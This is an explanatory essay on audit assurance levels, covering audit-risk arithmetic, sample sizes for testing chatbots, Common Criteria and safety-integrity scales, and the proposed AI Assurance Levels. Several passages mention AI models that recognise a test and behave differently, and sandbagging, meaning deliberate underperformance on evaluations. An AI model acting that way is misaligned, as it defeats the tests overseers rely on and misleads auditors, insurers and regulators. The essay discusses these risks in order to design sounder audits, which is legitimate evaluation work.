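False alarms make a clean opinion less reliable. If the auditor wrongly rejected 10 per cent of the sound statements, she would approve 540 of them instead of 600. The 50 wrong approvals would make up 50 of 590 clean opinions, or about 8.5 per cent. In one of Kinney's examples, allowing for false alarms raises the chance of error from 0.99 to 1.16 per cent.

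IFAC excludes the risk of false alarms from audit risk and describes it as "ordinarily insignificant". But Johnstone argues that calculating the probability that an accepted statement is correct requires knowing both of the test's error rates. Woodhead, Dixon and Skerratt, in *The impact of false rejection risk on posterior audit risk measurement*, relate the chance of rejection to the size of the error. An account with errors just below materiality can look very much like one with errors just above it, so a test that catches the second will often reject the first.

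The correction also increases the work the auditor should do. To bring the chance of error after a clean audit down to 5 per cent, the haulage company's auditor would need a detection risk of about 7.9 per cent, which means a sample of 50 invoices instead of 41. In Leslie's example with a 75 per cent chance of error, the corrected sample is more than twice as large as the one multiplication gives.

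Kinney agreed with most of Leslie's analysis but doubted that the underestimate did much harm in practice. An auditor who strongly expected a material error would probably estimate its size and ask the company to correct it, rather than run a test to decide whether to accept the account. This is a reasonable defence of experienced auditors, but it relies on them ignoring the formula when it is most misleading.

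### Lack of evidence and evidence of error

The Bayesian calculation needs a starting probability, and an auditor new to a company may have little basis for one. Leslie quotes an American standard that dealt with this by setting inherent risk "conservatively at one". As a probability, that would mean that a material error was certain to arise, but the auditor presumably means that she has no assurance yet that the account is correct.

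Rajendra Srivastava and Glenn Shafer proposed interpreting such numbers with the theory of belief functions instead. *The Belief-Function Approach to Aggregating Audit Evidence* reports their argument that probability cannot fully describe the uncertainty in audit evidence. In ordinary probability, the chances that a statement is right and that it is wrong must add up to 1, whereas a belief function lets the auditor leave some belief uncommitted.

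An AI company might claim that it runs only the models on a list it has given the auditor. Before she has seen any evidence, the auditor assigns 0 to "the list is complete" and 0 to "the list is incomplete", and leaves 1 uncommitted. Later, the company's logs might give the claim some support while an engineer's account contradicts it. She might then assign 0.4 to each side and leave 0.2 uncommitted. An auditor using ordinary probability might say "50 per cent" in both situations, even though she has no evidence in the first and serious evidence of a problem in the second.

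The *plausibility* of an error is 1 minus the support for the statement being correct. It is 1 before the audit begins, when the auditor has no evidence either way. Each independent piece of favourable evidence multiplies it by 1 minus the support that piece gives. If the nature of the business gives 0.2 support for a statement, the controls give 0.5 and the auditor's tests give 0.875, the plausibility of error is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.125, or 5 per cent.

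This is the same calculation as in the audit risk model. *Audit Risk Formula with Mixed Evidence* describes how Srivastava and Shafer showed that each risk in the American model can be read as the plausibility of a material misstatement. On this reading, the 5 per cent is valid and means that the auditor has 95 per cent support for the statement, no evidence against it and 5 per cent of her belief uncommitted.

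This fits how auditors talk, but it is less helpful to the people who rely on them. An insurer setting a premium wants to know how often companies with clean reports turn out to have a problem, which a plausibility of 5 per cent does not measure. The calculation also gets more complicated when some evidence points to an error, because the auditor must then combine it with evidence that points the other way. The theory's most useful lesson for levels of assurance is probably that a report should distinguish "we found signs of a problem" from "we had no way to check".

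### What a run of clean tests supports

The sampling arithmetic behind the 41 invoices also applies to tests of AI systems. Suppose an auditor draws 59 requests at random from a large collection of requests for attack code, and a chatbot refuses all 59. If the chatbot would have complied with 5 per cent of the collection, the chance of this result would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 4.8 per cent. The auditor can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the chatbot would comply with fewer than 5 per cent of the requests in the collection.

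If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. The auditor needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent for 95 per cent confidence, or to 20 per cent for 80 per cent confidence.

| Claim | Confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% fail | 80% | 32 |
| Fewer than 5% fail | 95% | 59 |
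| Fewer than 1% fail | 95% | 299 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 fail | 95% | 29,956 |

For 95 per cent confidence, the number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. Raising confidence from 80 to 95 per cent takes only 27 more trials, but supporting a claim that failures are rare takes a great many. If a chatbot received a million such requests a year, a failure rate just under 1 per cent would still mean almost 10,000 harmful answers.

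The figure of about 60 is old in financial auditing. Kinney explains that an American standard gave a sample of 60 as an example for a tolerable error rate of 5 per cent and a 5 per cent risk of relying on a control too much. The example was meant to show auditors who did not use statistics that samples of 5 or 10 items were far too small. Leslie complained that auditors around the world had adopted 60 as a standard. Kinney replied that Leslie had cited no evidence, and that if this was true, samples had probably become larger as a result.

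"95 per cent confidence" means that, if the claim were false, the auditor would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. It does not mean a 95 per cent chance that the claim is true. That chance also depends on how likely the claim was beforehand, as it does after a clean audit.

Leslie shows how much the probabilities assumed before sampling can matter. If every error rate from 0 to 99 per cent were equally likely before sampling, a clean sample of 100 would leave a 4.67 per cent chance that the true rate was 3 per cent or more. This is very close to the 4.76 per cent chance of drawing a clean sample when the true rate is exactly 3 per cent. But if the true rate were equally likely to be just above or just below 3 per cent, a clean sample of 115 would still leave an almost 50 per cent chance of a material error, because a clean sample is about equally likely in either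 case.

The arithmetic also depends on four assumptions about the test:

- **Random choice.** The auditor must draw the requests at random from the collection that her claim is about. A sample of ordinary customer requests supports no claim about people who are trying to break the system, and attackers will repeat whatever works.
- **Independent trials.** Fifty-nine rewordings of one question are closer to a single trial than to 59.
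- **A reliable test.** If the person or program that grades the answers misses 40 per cent of the harmful ones, 59 apparent refusals support only "fewer than about 8 per cent", not "fewer than 5 per cent".
- **The same behaviour when tested.** A model that recognises a test may refuse requests that it would otherwise fulfil, and a company that knows when the test will take place may tighten its filters for the week.

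The last assumption rarely causes trouble with invoices, which don't change when an auditor looks at them, but it is a serious concern with AI systems. The AAL paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), includes investigating sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) in the auditor's work at AAL-2. It also recommends test environments where the company can't observe or influence the tests.

Running ten times as many trials would not make any of these assumptions more likely to be true. If the model refuses only because it has recognised a test, it will probably refuse all 590 requests as well.

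### Adding the chance that an assumption fails

An auditor's conclusion can be wrong even though her assumptions hold, because she was unlucky in her sample. It can also be wrong because an assumption was false. Putting the two together gives:

chance of being wrong = (chance of being wrong if the assumptions hold × chance that they hold) + (chance of being wrong if they fail × chance that they fail)

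Usually, nobody knows how likely the conclusion is to be wrong if the assumptions fail, but neither that chance nor the chance that the assumptions hold can be more than 1. The chance that the conclusion is wrong is therefore at most the chance that it is wrong if the assumptions hold, plus the chance that they fail.

Suppose these figures are 5 per cent and 20 per cent. Adding them gives a limit of 25 per cent. The exact worst case is 24 per cent (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.20), because the 5 per cent applies only in the 80 per cent of cases where the assumptions hold.

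More testing can reduce only the 5 per cent. If the auditor tested enough to cut it to 1 per cent, the worst case would still be 20.8 per cent, and even perfect testing would leave it at 20 per cent. If she instead kept the same tests and checked the assumptions until the chance of their failing was 10 per cent, the worst case would fall to 14.5 per cent.

IFAC warns that obtaining more evidence may not make up for its poor quality. For example, if one of the haulage company's depots never sent its records to head office, an auditor who drew 5,900 invoices from head office, instead of the 59 in this calculation, would still find none from that depot.

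The calculation also quantifies the disagreement over the head of safety's signed letter about unlisted models. The auditor was 97 per cent confident in the letter and the insurer 75 per cent. If the rest of the audit has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that the audit's conclusion is wrong is at most about 8 per cent for the auditor and 29 per cent for the insurer. Nearly all of the difference comes from the letter, since both have the same report and test results.

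The worst case may be too pessimistic. If the company had an unlisted but harmless model, the letter would be false, but a conclusion that the company posed little danger could still be true. If a failed assumption made the conclusion wrong only half the time, the chance of a wrong conclusion in the first example would be 14 per cent rather than 24 per cent. However, the auditor would need a reason for choosing "half", and she often won't have one because she knows too little about how an assumption might fail.

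In this calculation, the chance of being wrong if the assumptions hold must be the chance that a *favourable conclusion* is wrong, like the 7.7 per cent in the haulage example. It is not a detection risk of 12.5 per cent, or the 5 per cent left over from "95 per cent confidence".

If an audit relies on five assumptions and each has a 4 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 20 per cent. An auditor who finds each assumption quite safe may therefore be too confident that all of them hold.

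These assumptions include the auditor's own risk assessments. Kinney gives the example of an auditor who puts the risk that controls miss an error at 0.30 when it is 0.50, and notes that none of the formulas he and Leslie discuss allows for this. If control risk at the 1,000 companies were 0.8 instead of 0.5, 640 would have an uncorrected error. The auditor would miss the error at 80 of these and approve 360 sound statements, so about 18 per cent of her clean opinions would be wrong, though she would still calculate 7.7 per cent.

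### Whether levels should have percentages

Neither the professional standards nor the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) give a percentage for any level. IFAC allows auditors to use a mathematical model in planning but does not require one. At AAL-1, the auditor has "some degree of confidence", and at AAL-3 the conclusion is "highly likely to be true". At AAL-4, few sources of error remain likely enough to matter, and the auditor monitors those closely and quantifies them well. The description does not specify how to do this or how small they must be.

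In accounting, part of the reason may be how committees write standards. Kinney, who took part in the American board's discussions, found that firms with highly structured methods generally voted for more structure and firms without them voted against it. A simple formula with a few words of explanation was unlikely to be technically correct, and a complicated one would not get enough votes.

People can also give a published figure more authority than anyone intended. Leslie notes that the 5 per cent audit risk in an American standard was apparently meant as an illustration but seemed to have become a standard itself. The same could easily happen if an AI framework gave "95 per cent" as an example for AAL-3. Companies would quote it, although no one had shown that 95 in 100 such conclusions were correct.

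The more serious objection is that nobody has the data to estimate the probabilities. The 7.7 per cent figure depends on a 40 per cent chance of error, which is invented for this example. In a real audit, the auditor would have to estimate it using judgment. Financial auditors can base that judgment on experience with many similar companies. But very few companies build frontier AI, their systems change quickly, and auditors have only begun to examine them, so no one yet has data on how often such a company hides a training run from its auditor.

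Leaving out numbers has drawbacks too. One reader may take "highly likely" to mean 80 per cent and another 99 per cent, so they could agree on every word of a report but disagree about whether to rely on it. Words are also hard to check afterwards. If an auditor gives 100 conclusions a 95 per cent chance of being right and 20 prove wrong, people can see that she was overconfident. If she called them all "highly likely" instead, she could say that she meant 80 per cent.

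Using numbers can also make it harder for auditors to do too little work. Kinney had heard of a firm that did not use the audit risk formula because the samples it required were too large, but he had never heard critics say they avoided it because they wanted larger samples than it required.

Choosing a level also requires at least a rough idea of the probabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a lower level may be appropriate when a higher one would cost more than the extra assurance is worth. Suppose an insurer would lose $50 million by relying on a wrong conclusion, and a further $1 million of checking would reduce the chance of this from 24 to 14.5 per cent. The checking would reduce the insurer's average loss by $4.75 million, which is well above its cost. If the insurer stood to lose only $5 million, the reduction would be $475,000, which is less than the checking would cost.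 These sums are invented, but anyone choosing between levels has to make this kind of comparison, even if only by instinct.

Assigning a fixed percentage to each level would be a mistake at present, because it would combine measurable test results with doubts about honesty and completeness that auditors mostly can't quantify. Auditors could still publish the figures they can support. For example, they might report that a system failed none of 299 randomly chosen tests, which supports a failure rate below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. They would then list the assumptions behind that claim and explain how they checked each one.

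The insurer could then apply its own 75 per cent to the signed letter, and a more trusting reader could apply 97. Many readers will not know what figure to use, so an auditor with relevant experience might offer a range, marked as her judgment. Such ranges would become more useful if someone later recorded which conclusions had proved wrong, and whether the cause was an unlucky sample or a false assumption.

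## How a level of assurance differs from a safety rating, a scope and a verdict

Readers often wrongly take a high level of assurance to mean that the product is safe, that the auditor claimed a great deal in the conclusion, that the auditor examined the whole company, or that the result was favourable. Buyers have misread older security and engineering scales in much the same ways.

### Confidence and safety

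Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 requests for attack code at random from a large collection, and a company's chatbot fulfils 400 of them. She has checked that it is the same chatbot customers use, so she can report with 95 per cent confidence that their chatbot would fulfil about 37 to 43 per cent of the collection. Her level of assurance is high even though the chatbot's safeguards are poor.

Another auditor spends an afternoon testing a rival chatbot that is very well protected. He tries six requests, and the chatbot refuses them all. A chatbot that fulfilled 39 per cent of such requests would still refuse all six about one time in twenty, so his level of assurance is very low even though the product is good. An insurer should turn away the company whose chatbot is poorly protected, but doesn't yet know enough to decide about the rival.

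*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) accepts that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Most of its examples are favourable, however, because it expects companies to cooperate with auditors and have the chance to fix problems before publication. If this happens, most published reports at high levels will contain good news. Readers may then come to treat a high level as a sign of safety, which would mislead them about a company that fixed nothing.

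### Strong and weak claims

One company claims that nobody can get its chatbot to help with a cyberattack, and two testers have tried for a week without success. Another company claims only that its board has approved a written policy on such requests. An auditor reads the policy, finds the vote in the minutes and interviews two directors. She can be almost certain that the policy exists, while a week of failed attempts barely supports the claim about the chatbot. An insurer would still learn very little from her work, because a board can approve a policy that nobody follows.

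An auditor can also raise her confidence by weakening the claim, without gathering new evidence. After 59 straight refusals, she can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 5 per cent and 99.8 per cent confident that it is below 10 per cent, but only 45 per cent confident that it is below 1 per cent. A contract that requires "high assurance" without specifying the claim therefore gives the company a reason to claim less.

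### One product and the whole company

An auditor spends six months on a company's main chatbot, with access to the weights, the logs and the engineers, and reaches a nearly certain conclusion about it. The company also uses an unreleased model to write code on its internal network. She never saw that model, so her report provides no assurance about it.

Her colleague spends six months at a similar company, but divides his time between its ten systems and the people who decide on releases. He is less certain about any one system than she is about her chatbot. A regulator worried about the whole company would still learn more from his report.

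The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) combine scope with confidence. An AAL-1 audit focuses on a particular system, and audits at higher levels cover more of the company and examine it more closely. This prevents a company from earning a high level by showing auditors only the product that behaves best. But the auditor who spent six months on one chatbot has no obvious level to assign, because she went much deeper than AAL-1 requires and covered too little of the company for AAL-3.

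### Verdicts and refused access

An auditor can reach an unfavourable verdict at a high level of assurance, or a favourable one at a low level. The haulage company that left a depot out of its emissions figure got a clean conclusion at limited assurance, but would have got an unfavourable one at reasonable assurance if it had refused to correct the figure.

Auditors of financial statements choose one of four opinions. An unmodified opinion, often called a clean one, means the auditor considers the accounts correct in all material respects. International Standard on Auditing 705 sets out the other three, and the choice among them depends on what went wrong and how far the effects could reach.

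| Problem | Material, but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An effect is pervasive if it spreads beyond particular items in the accounts, affects a substantial part of them, or is fundamental to understanding them. Suppose an auditor applied the same opinions to an AI company's promise that a safety committee would approve every release. If the committee had approved all but one important release, she would give a qualified opinion, stating that the company kept its promise except for that release. If it had approved hardly any, she would give an adverse opinion. If the company had kept no usable record of approvals, she would disclaim an opinion.

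An adverse opinion requires as much evidence as a clean one, because the auditor is asserting that the accounts are wrong. A disclaimer provides no assurance in either direction, so an investor would be wrong to treat it as a mild adverse opinion or to take comfort from the lack of any reported error.

Auditors call a restriction on their evidence a scope limitation. Some limitations are accidental, as when a fire destroys the records. If management imposes the restriction after the audit has begun, and it could lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, the auditor must ask management to remove it. If management refuses, the auditor takes the matter to the board or its equivalent and looks for another way to get the evidence. For example, an auditor denied an AI company's computing logs might try the invoices from its cloud provider.

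If no alternative works, the auditor qualifies her opinion when the possible effects are material but confined. When they could be pervasive, she withdraws from the audit if that is legal and practicable, and otherwise disclaims an opinion. She should also consider why management refused, since the refusal may change her view of the risk of fraud. If management proposes a restriction this severe before hiring her, she should normally decline the job.

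The IAASB does not accept a lack of evidence for reasonable assurance as a reason for an auditor to switch to limited assurance partway through an engagement. If it did, a company could refuse to provide its logs and still receive a clean conclusion at the lower level, and readers would never learn about the refusal. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) carry a similar risk because they depend partly on access. A company that agreed to an AAL-2 audit and then withheld key records might settle for an AAL-1 report, which should at least disclose what the company withheld.

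### What each Common Criteria level adds

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, grade evaluations by evaluation assurance level (EAL), from EAL1 to EAL7. An evaluator compares the product with a security target, a document that lists the security functions the product is supposed to have. The security target may follow a protection profile, which is a standard set of requirements for a type of product, such as operating systems.

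Common Criteria (2022) describes what evaluators examine at each level. From EAL2, they must also show that the product resists attackers of a given "attack potential", a measure based on factors such as expertise, time and equipment.

| Level | What the evaluation adds | Attack potential resisted |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Tests of the product as customers receive it, its manuals, and a search for publicly known weaknesses | None stated |
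| EAL2 | The developer's basic design and test results, with a sample of the tests repeated; secure delivery | Basic |
| EAL3 | More complete testing, and controls against tampering during development | Basic |
| EAL4 | A full description of the interfaces, a more detailed design, and source code or its equivalent | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Design descriptions in a more precise, semi-formal notation, and a better-structured product | Moderate |
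| EAL6 | A mathematical model of selected security policies, and a simple, layered design | High |
| EAL7 | Formal comparison between descriptions of the design, and all of the developer's tests repeated | High |

An evaluator can complete an EAL1 evaluation without the developer's help. At EAL2 the developer must provide design information, but should not need to do more than good commercial practice requires. EAL4 is the highest level likely to be economical for an existing product line, and EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function that suits extensive mathematical analysis.

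Evaluators test a product against the same strength of attacker at EAL2 and EAL3, and likewise at EAL6 and EAL7. The higher level in each pair gives buyers more reason to believe that the product resists that attacker, but it does not cover stronger ones. A buyer worried about stronger attackers therefore gains little from paying for EAL3 instead of EAL2.

A plus sign, as in "EAL4+", means the evaluation included something beyond the standard package, but a buyer can't tell from the plus sign alone what was added. Developers often add procedures for fixing flaws after release, which are valuable but don't make the product harder to attack at the time of the evaluation.

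Microsoft reported that an Australian programme had certified Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 at EAL1 while an American evaluation at EAL4+ was still under way. Microsoft later announced the second certification in *Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 are Common Criteria Certified at EAL4+*. Apart from updates, customers had the same software before and after the second certification, but evaluators had examined it more closely.

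The standard also treats scope separately. Its EALs apply to individual products, and it has another set of packages for systems assembled from products that have been evaluated or are being evaluated. A system built from two certified products is therefore not automatically certified.

### Windows 2000 at EAL4

In October 2002, Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had been certified at EAL4. It promoted the certificate heavily, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). Jonathan Shapiro, an operating system security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, received so many questions about the certificate that he wrote an article explaining what it meant.

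In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro pointed readers to the requirements behind the EAL4 number. Microsoft had sponsored an evaluation of Windows against the Controlled Access Protection Profile (CAPP), with some additions. That profile assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and threats from inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. It was not meant for systems needing protection from determined, well-funded attackers, and it did not fully address malicious developers or administrators.

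Shapiro says more bluntly that a buyer who wanted to stay within these assumptions should not connect the computer to the internet, use email on it, or install software from anyone he did not trust completely. Most buyers of Windows 2000 intended to do all three, so the evaluators could have done everything correctly and still reached a conclusion that didn't apply to their offices.

Shapiro compared this to software that paints the screen red. If a customer needs a black screen, a highly reliable evaluation showing that the software always paints it red does not help. For the same reason, Shapiro saw little point in evaluating Windows more thoroughly against CAPP, since that would only have made people surer that it met requirements he considered inadequate.

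He acknowledged that CAPP was the most complete standard profile for operating systems at the time, so Microsoft may not have had a better one to choose. He also thought commercial Unix-like systems such as Linux were no better in this respect.

His criticism of the level itself is less convincing. He likened EAL4 to an accounting audit in which the auditor checks that the paperwork exists but never checks a number, and wrote that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. He seems to have overstated this, because the edition in force in 2002 required evaluators to look at part of the implementation at EAL4. Under the 2022 text, they must also test the product independently and analyse its implementation. He had a stake in the subject, as he was developing a rival research system, EROS, which he expected to reach EAL7 eventually.

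A higher assurance level would not have fixed the mismatch between the profile and the buyers, because even an EAL7 evaluation against CAPP would have assumed friendly users.

Some of the confusion came from the wording of the standards. On a mailing list in November 2002, Shapiro (*Windows 2000 declared secure*, 2002) objected to the statement in CAPP that it suited environments with a "moderate" level of risk. He thought people in the Common Criteria community were so worried about making assurance look impossibly difficult that they had allowed a kind of "grade inflation". The security specialist Adam Shostack pointed out in the same discussion that businesses considered EAL4 products good enough for serious use. Shapiro agreed, but said the businesses were wrong, because attackers routinely broke into such systems.

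A later blog post, *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), complained that people kept citing Shapiro's article as though it had discredited the Common Criteria. The post agreed with Shapiro's general idea, but argued that people often overstate what an EAL shows about a product's security. It also noted that protection profiles are optional and had not caught on the way their designers probably expected. Without a profile, a buyer has to read the product's security target, often written by the vendor, to find out what the evaluators tested.

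### Levels that name an attacker

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/881 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Cybersecurity Act, has three assurance levels for certified products and services: basic, substantial and high. Under Article 52, which Prighter's *Cybersecurity Certification Framework* reproduces, the level must match the risk of the intended use, judged by the probability and impact of an incident. A company certifying a control system for a power station would therefore start by considering the damage an attack on it could do.

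The rest of the article links each level to a kind of attack. Basic certification aims to minimise known basic risks, and evaluators must at least review the technical documentation. Substantial certification also covers attackers with limited skills and resources, so evaluators check for publicly known vulnerabilities and test whether the security functions work. High certification covers state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources, and requires penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in.

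A buyer learns more about the adversary from these levels than from the name "EAL4", but "high" is still a broad category. The European Union's certification scheme for IT products, which is built on the Common Criteria, awards "high" to products that have passed the vulnerability analysis required at EAL4 or a more demanding one. The EAL4 analysis corresponds to an enhanced-basic attacker, the second-lowest of four grades in the Common Criteria, although a buyer might reasonably expect "high" to mean the top grade.

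An amendment published in January 2025 extended the Act to managed security services, such as outsourced monitoring, without changing the three levels. In January 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the whole Act. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the proposal would keep basic, substantial and high, and would require certification schemes to include an assurance level, which the present Act only allows. The proposal had still not completed the legislative process at the start of December 2026, according to *Страны ЕС отказались от идеи объявлять целые государства киберугрозой* (2026), a Russian news item based on POLITICO's reporting.

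### Levels based on failure rates and consequences

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each sets a target for how rarely a particular safety function may fail. For a function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency valve, SIL 1 allows failure on between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows failure on between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

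If pressure in a chemical tank rose dangerously once every ten years and a SIL 2 valve were the only protection, the valve would fail once every 1,000 to 10,000 years. This figure is useful for estimating the risk of an explosion caused by high pressure in that tank, but it doesn't cover a fire in the warehouse next door, and the calculation assumes that nobody has sabotaged the valve.

Setting a target also does not show that the function meets it. Engineers can use records of similar parts to estimate how often a valve or sensor will break, but software fails because of design mistakes, which are much harder to count. For a function in continuous use, SIL 4 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Showing this by testing alone, at 95 per cent confidence, would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or some 34,000 years on one machine. For software, the standard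 therefore relies on design, checking and testing methods that become stricter at higher levels.

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, assigns levels according to the consequences of failure. Software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, such as a crash, is Level A. Levels B, C and D cover hazardous, major and minor effects, and Level E covers software whose failure would not affect safety. The level is therefore known before anyone has written the program, and a badly written flight control program would still be Level A.

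The level then determines how much evidence the developer must produce. Level A has 71 objectives, Level B has 69, Level C has 62 and Level D has 26. At Level C, tests must execute every statement in the program. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can independently affect the decision's outcome. The standard does not convert any of this into a failure rate, so a safety engineer can't use "Level A" as a probability in a calculation.

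| Scale | What it grades | Assumed adversary | Evidence required | Common wrong inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, EAL1 to EAL7 | Depth of evaluation against stated requirements | Attackers of basic to high potential from EAL2, within the profile's assumptions | Tests and documents, then source code, then formal models | A higher number means a more secure product |
| EU Cybersecurity Act, basic to high | Assurance suited to the risk of the intended use | From basic known attacks to skilled, well-resourced attackers | Document review, then functional tests, then penetration tests | A "high" product is safe from the best attackers |
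| IEC 61508, SIL 1 to SIL 4 | Target failure rate of one safety function | None in the target rates | Hardware failure data and prescribed software methods | The whole plant meets the target, and someone has measured it |
| DO-178C, Level E to Level A | Severity of a failure's consequences | None; aviation has separate security standards | From no objectives to 71 | Level A software has a known, very low failure rate |

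Each of these labels is incomplete without its claim, its scope and, where people might attack the system, its adversary. "SIL 2" should appear with the name of the valve, and "EAL4" with the protection profile. For Windows 2000, Shapiro thought the most accurate form was "CAPP/EAL4", which at least lets a buyer look up the assumption about friendly users.

An AI audit may need to name several adversaries. Customers may try to misuse the model, outsiders may try to steal it, and the company may try to deceive the auditor. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The higher AALs are meant to address deception by the company, so an AAL-4 audit could establish beyond serious doubt that a chatbot resists only casual misuse. An insurer who took "very high assurance" to mean protection from expert criminals would make the same mistake as the buyers of Windows 2000.

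### Whether to publish a single number

If experienced buyers misread EAL4, that may be a reason not to publish such numbers. People rank them, so a product at EAL4 looks better than one at EAL3 even if the EAL4 evaluators assumed friendly users and the EAL3 evaluators assumed hostile ones. Purchasing departments also like numbers because they can write "EAL4 or above" in a contract without reading a profile, and a long explanation in the report won't help people who don't read it.

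The name of the new AI scale is also ambiguous. After completing most of the paper, Brundage and his co-authors learned that someone had already used "AI Assurance Level" with a very different meaning, and that "AAL" also stands for Authenticator Assurance Level, a grade for login methods. A company could truthfully advertise "AAL-3" for its login system, and a hurried customer might think auditors had examined its models.

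The Common Criteria community has partly moved away from general-purpose levels. The 2022 edition includes methods for tailoring evaluation activities to individual security functions. It also includes "exact conformance", under which an evaluation may not go beyond the scope of the profile it claims to follow. American certifiers now evaluate products against approved profiles of this kind and don't assign an EAL. Since 2014, participating countries have generally recognised each other's certificates only up to EAL2, unless the evaluation followed a jointly agreed profile. The standard still includes the levels, and ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) is a new edition of the part that contains them.

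The best reply to the objection is that people misread unlabelled audits even more. A customer who hears only that a chatbot has "passed an independent audit" may imagine months of work across the whole company, when in fact two people spent a week with the public version. The Windows 2000 certificate named a level and a profile, both public, so Shapiro could look up the assumptions and show that they did not fit ordinary offices. He could not have done this if Microsoft had announced only that outside experts had approved its security.

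This reply is plausible, but the Windows case shows only that a label helps an expert correct a misreading. Ordinary buyers may misread labelled certificates as often as unlabelled ones, and they might even trust a number more because it looks precise. Researchers could test this by giving insurers or purchasing managers the same AI audit with no level, with a level alone, and with a level attached to its claim and scope, then asking what they would rely on the audit for.

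For now, auditors should always print the level with a description of what the audit covered. A report's title might read "AAL-1: refusal of cyberattack requests, customer chatbot only, tested against amateur attackers". This is clumsy, and a marketing department would want to shorten it to "AAL-1 certified". The auditor can forbid that in the contract by allowing the company to quote the level only with the rest of the title.

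## The four AI Assurance Levels: access, work, auditors and cost

An "AAL-1" on the cover of a report is useful only to readers who know what it required the auditor to do. The requirements are in the paper that Brundage and his co-authors released on 15 January 2026, the day he announced AVERI, the non-profit institute that led the work. According to Fortune, the co-authors include more than 30 AI safety researchers and governance experts. Authorship did not imply endorsement of every claim, so they may not all agree on any particular requirement, price or date.

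Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, where he saw AI companies set their own norms for outside testing, with nobody forcing them to involve independent experts. He and his co-authors wanted to give this kind of work a shared vocabulary. They proposed four levels rather than a single standard for all audits because the confidence people need depends on the decision they face, and more checking costs more money.

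AVERI is a think tank and does not plan to become an audit firm, although Brundage mentions pilot audits. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards auditors could check, but no donor provides most of its money. Five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered it free use of their models. These ties are no reason to reject the scale, but AVERI has an interest in people buying more audits.

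The January paper calls its descriptions of the levels preliminary sketches, and says that policy analysis on the design of a future oversight body should also specify them more rigorously. AVERI now has a director of standards, Patricia Paskov (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026), but it does not appear to have published a fuller specification yet, so the January descriptions are still the ones to use.

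| Level | Authors' label | Duration | Access to models | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Requests through an interface, with some extras | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Moderate assurance | Months at least | Gray-box, for the key systems | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | High assurance | Several years | White-box, for all models | Several million dollars a year |
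| AAL-4 | Very high assurance | Continuous | The same, plus evidence from chips and tamper-evident logs | Several million dollars a year |

Access is cumulative, so an auditor at each level also has everything available at the levels below.

### AAL-1: a few weeks with one system

An AAL-1 auditor examines a single system. She sends it requests through an API, the interface programs use to reach a model, and can compare several versions, including snapshots from different stages of training. She runs private tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, biological weapons or manipulation. She also does limited red-teaming, which means acting as an attacker would.

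The auditor can switch off the system's safety classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Suppose a chatbot writes working attack code in 2 of 200 attempts with the classifiers on, and in 120 of 200 with them off. The model itself complies more often than not, so the low rate that customers see depends on the classifiers, which an attacker may learn to evade. An auditor who saw only the results with the classifiers on might conclude that the model itself refuses such requests.

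She learns much less about the organisation. The company gives her an organisation chart, a list of key staff, an overview of its safety measures, written representations and attestations about how it trained the model. She also gets a limited amount of other private information about the system and the decisions behind it, and interviews key staff about who reports to whom. At the invented company whose safety committee must approve every release, she would learn who chairs the committee and hear from the head of safety that it approved this model, but she might never see the minutes.

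One evaluation organisation or a small team can do this work. The auditors must disclose conflicts of interest, but the independence requirements are lighter than at higher levels. The paper acknowledges that some other fields would not count such an engagement as an audit, but includes it because it still provides better evidence than a company's own assessment.

In one example of an AAL-1 conclusion, the auditors spend three weeks testing through an API and find "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This is a negative conclusion, like those in accountants' limited assurance reports. The words "reliably" and "novel" also narrow the claim. It could still hold if the system helped with one novel attack in ten, or with every well-known attack.

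The paper calls AAL-1 access black-box even though it includes the model's chain of thought (its intermediate reasoning) and logits, which the paper's glossary counts as gray-box. If one auditor read the reasoning and another saw only answers, both could write "AAL-1, black-box", and a reader couldn't tell which had the better chance of finding a problem.

### AAL-2: checking the company's own tests

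At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company's staff tell her. At AAL-2, she has more access and uses the company's documents to decide where to look, but she bases her conclusions mainly on evidence she gathers herself over several months.

She now sees samples of training and testing logs, parts of the training data, records of how the company allocated its computing power, and reports of past incidents. She can remove every safeguard and study it. The company also shows her its unredacted safety cases, and she verifies most or all of their steps.

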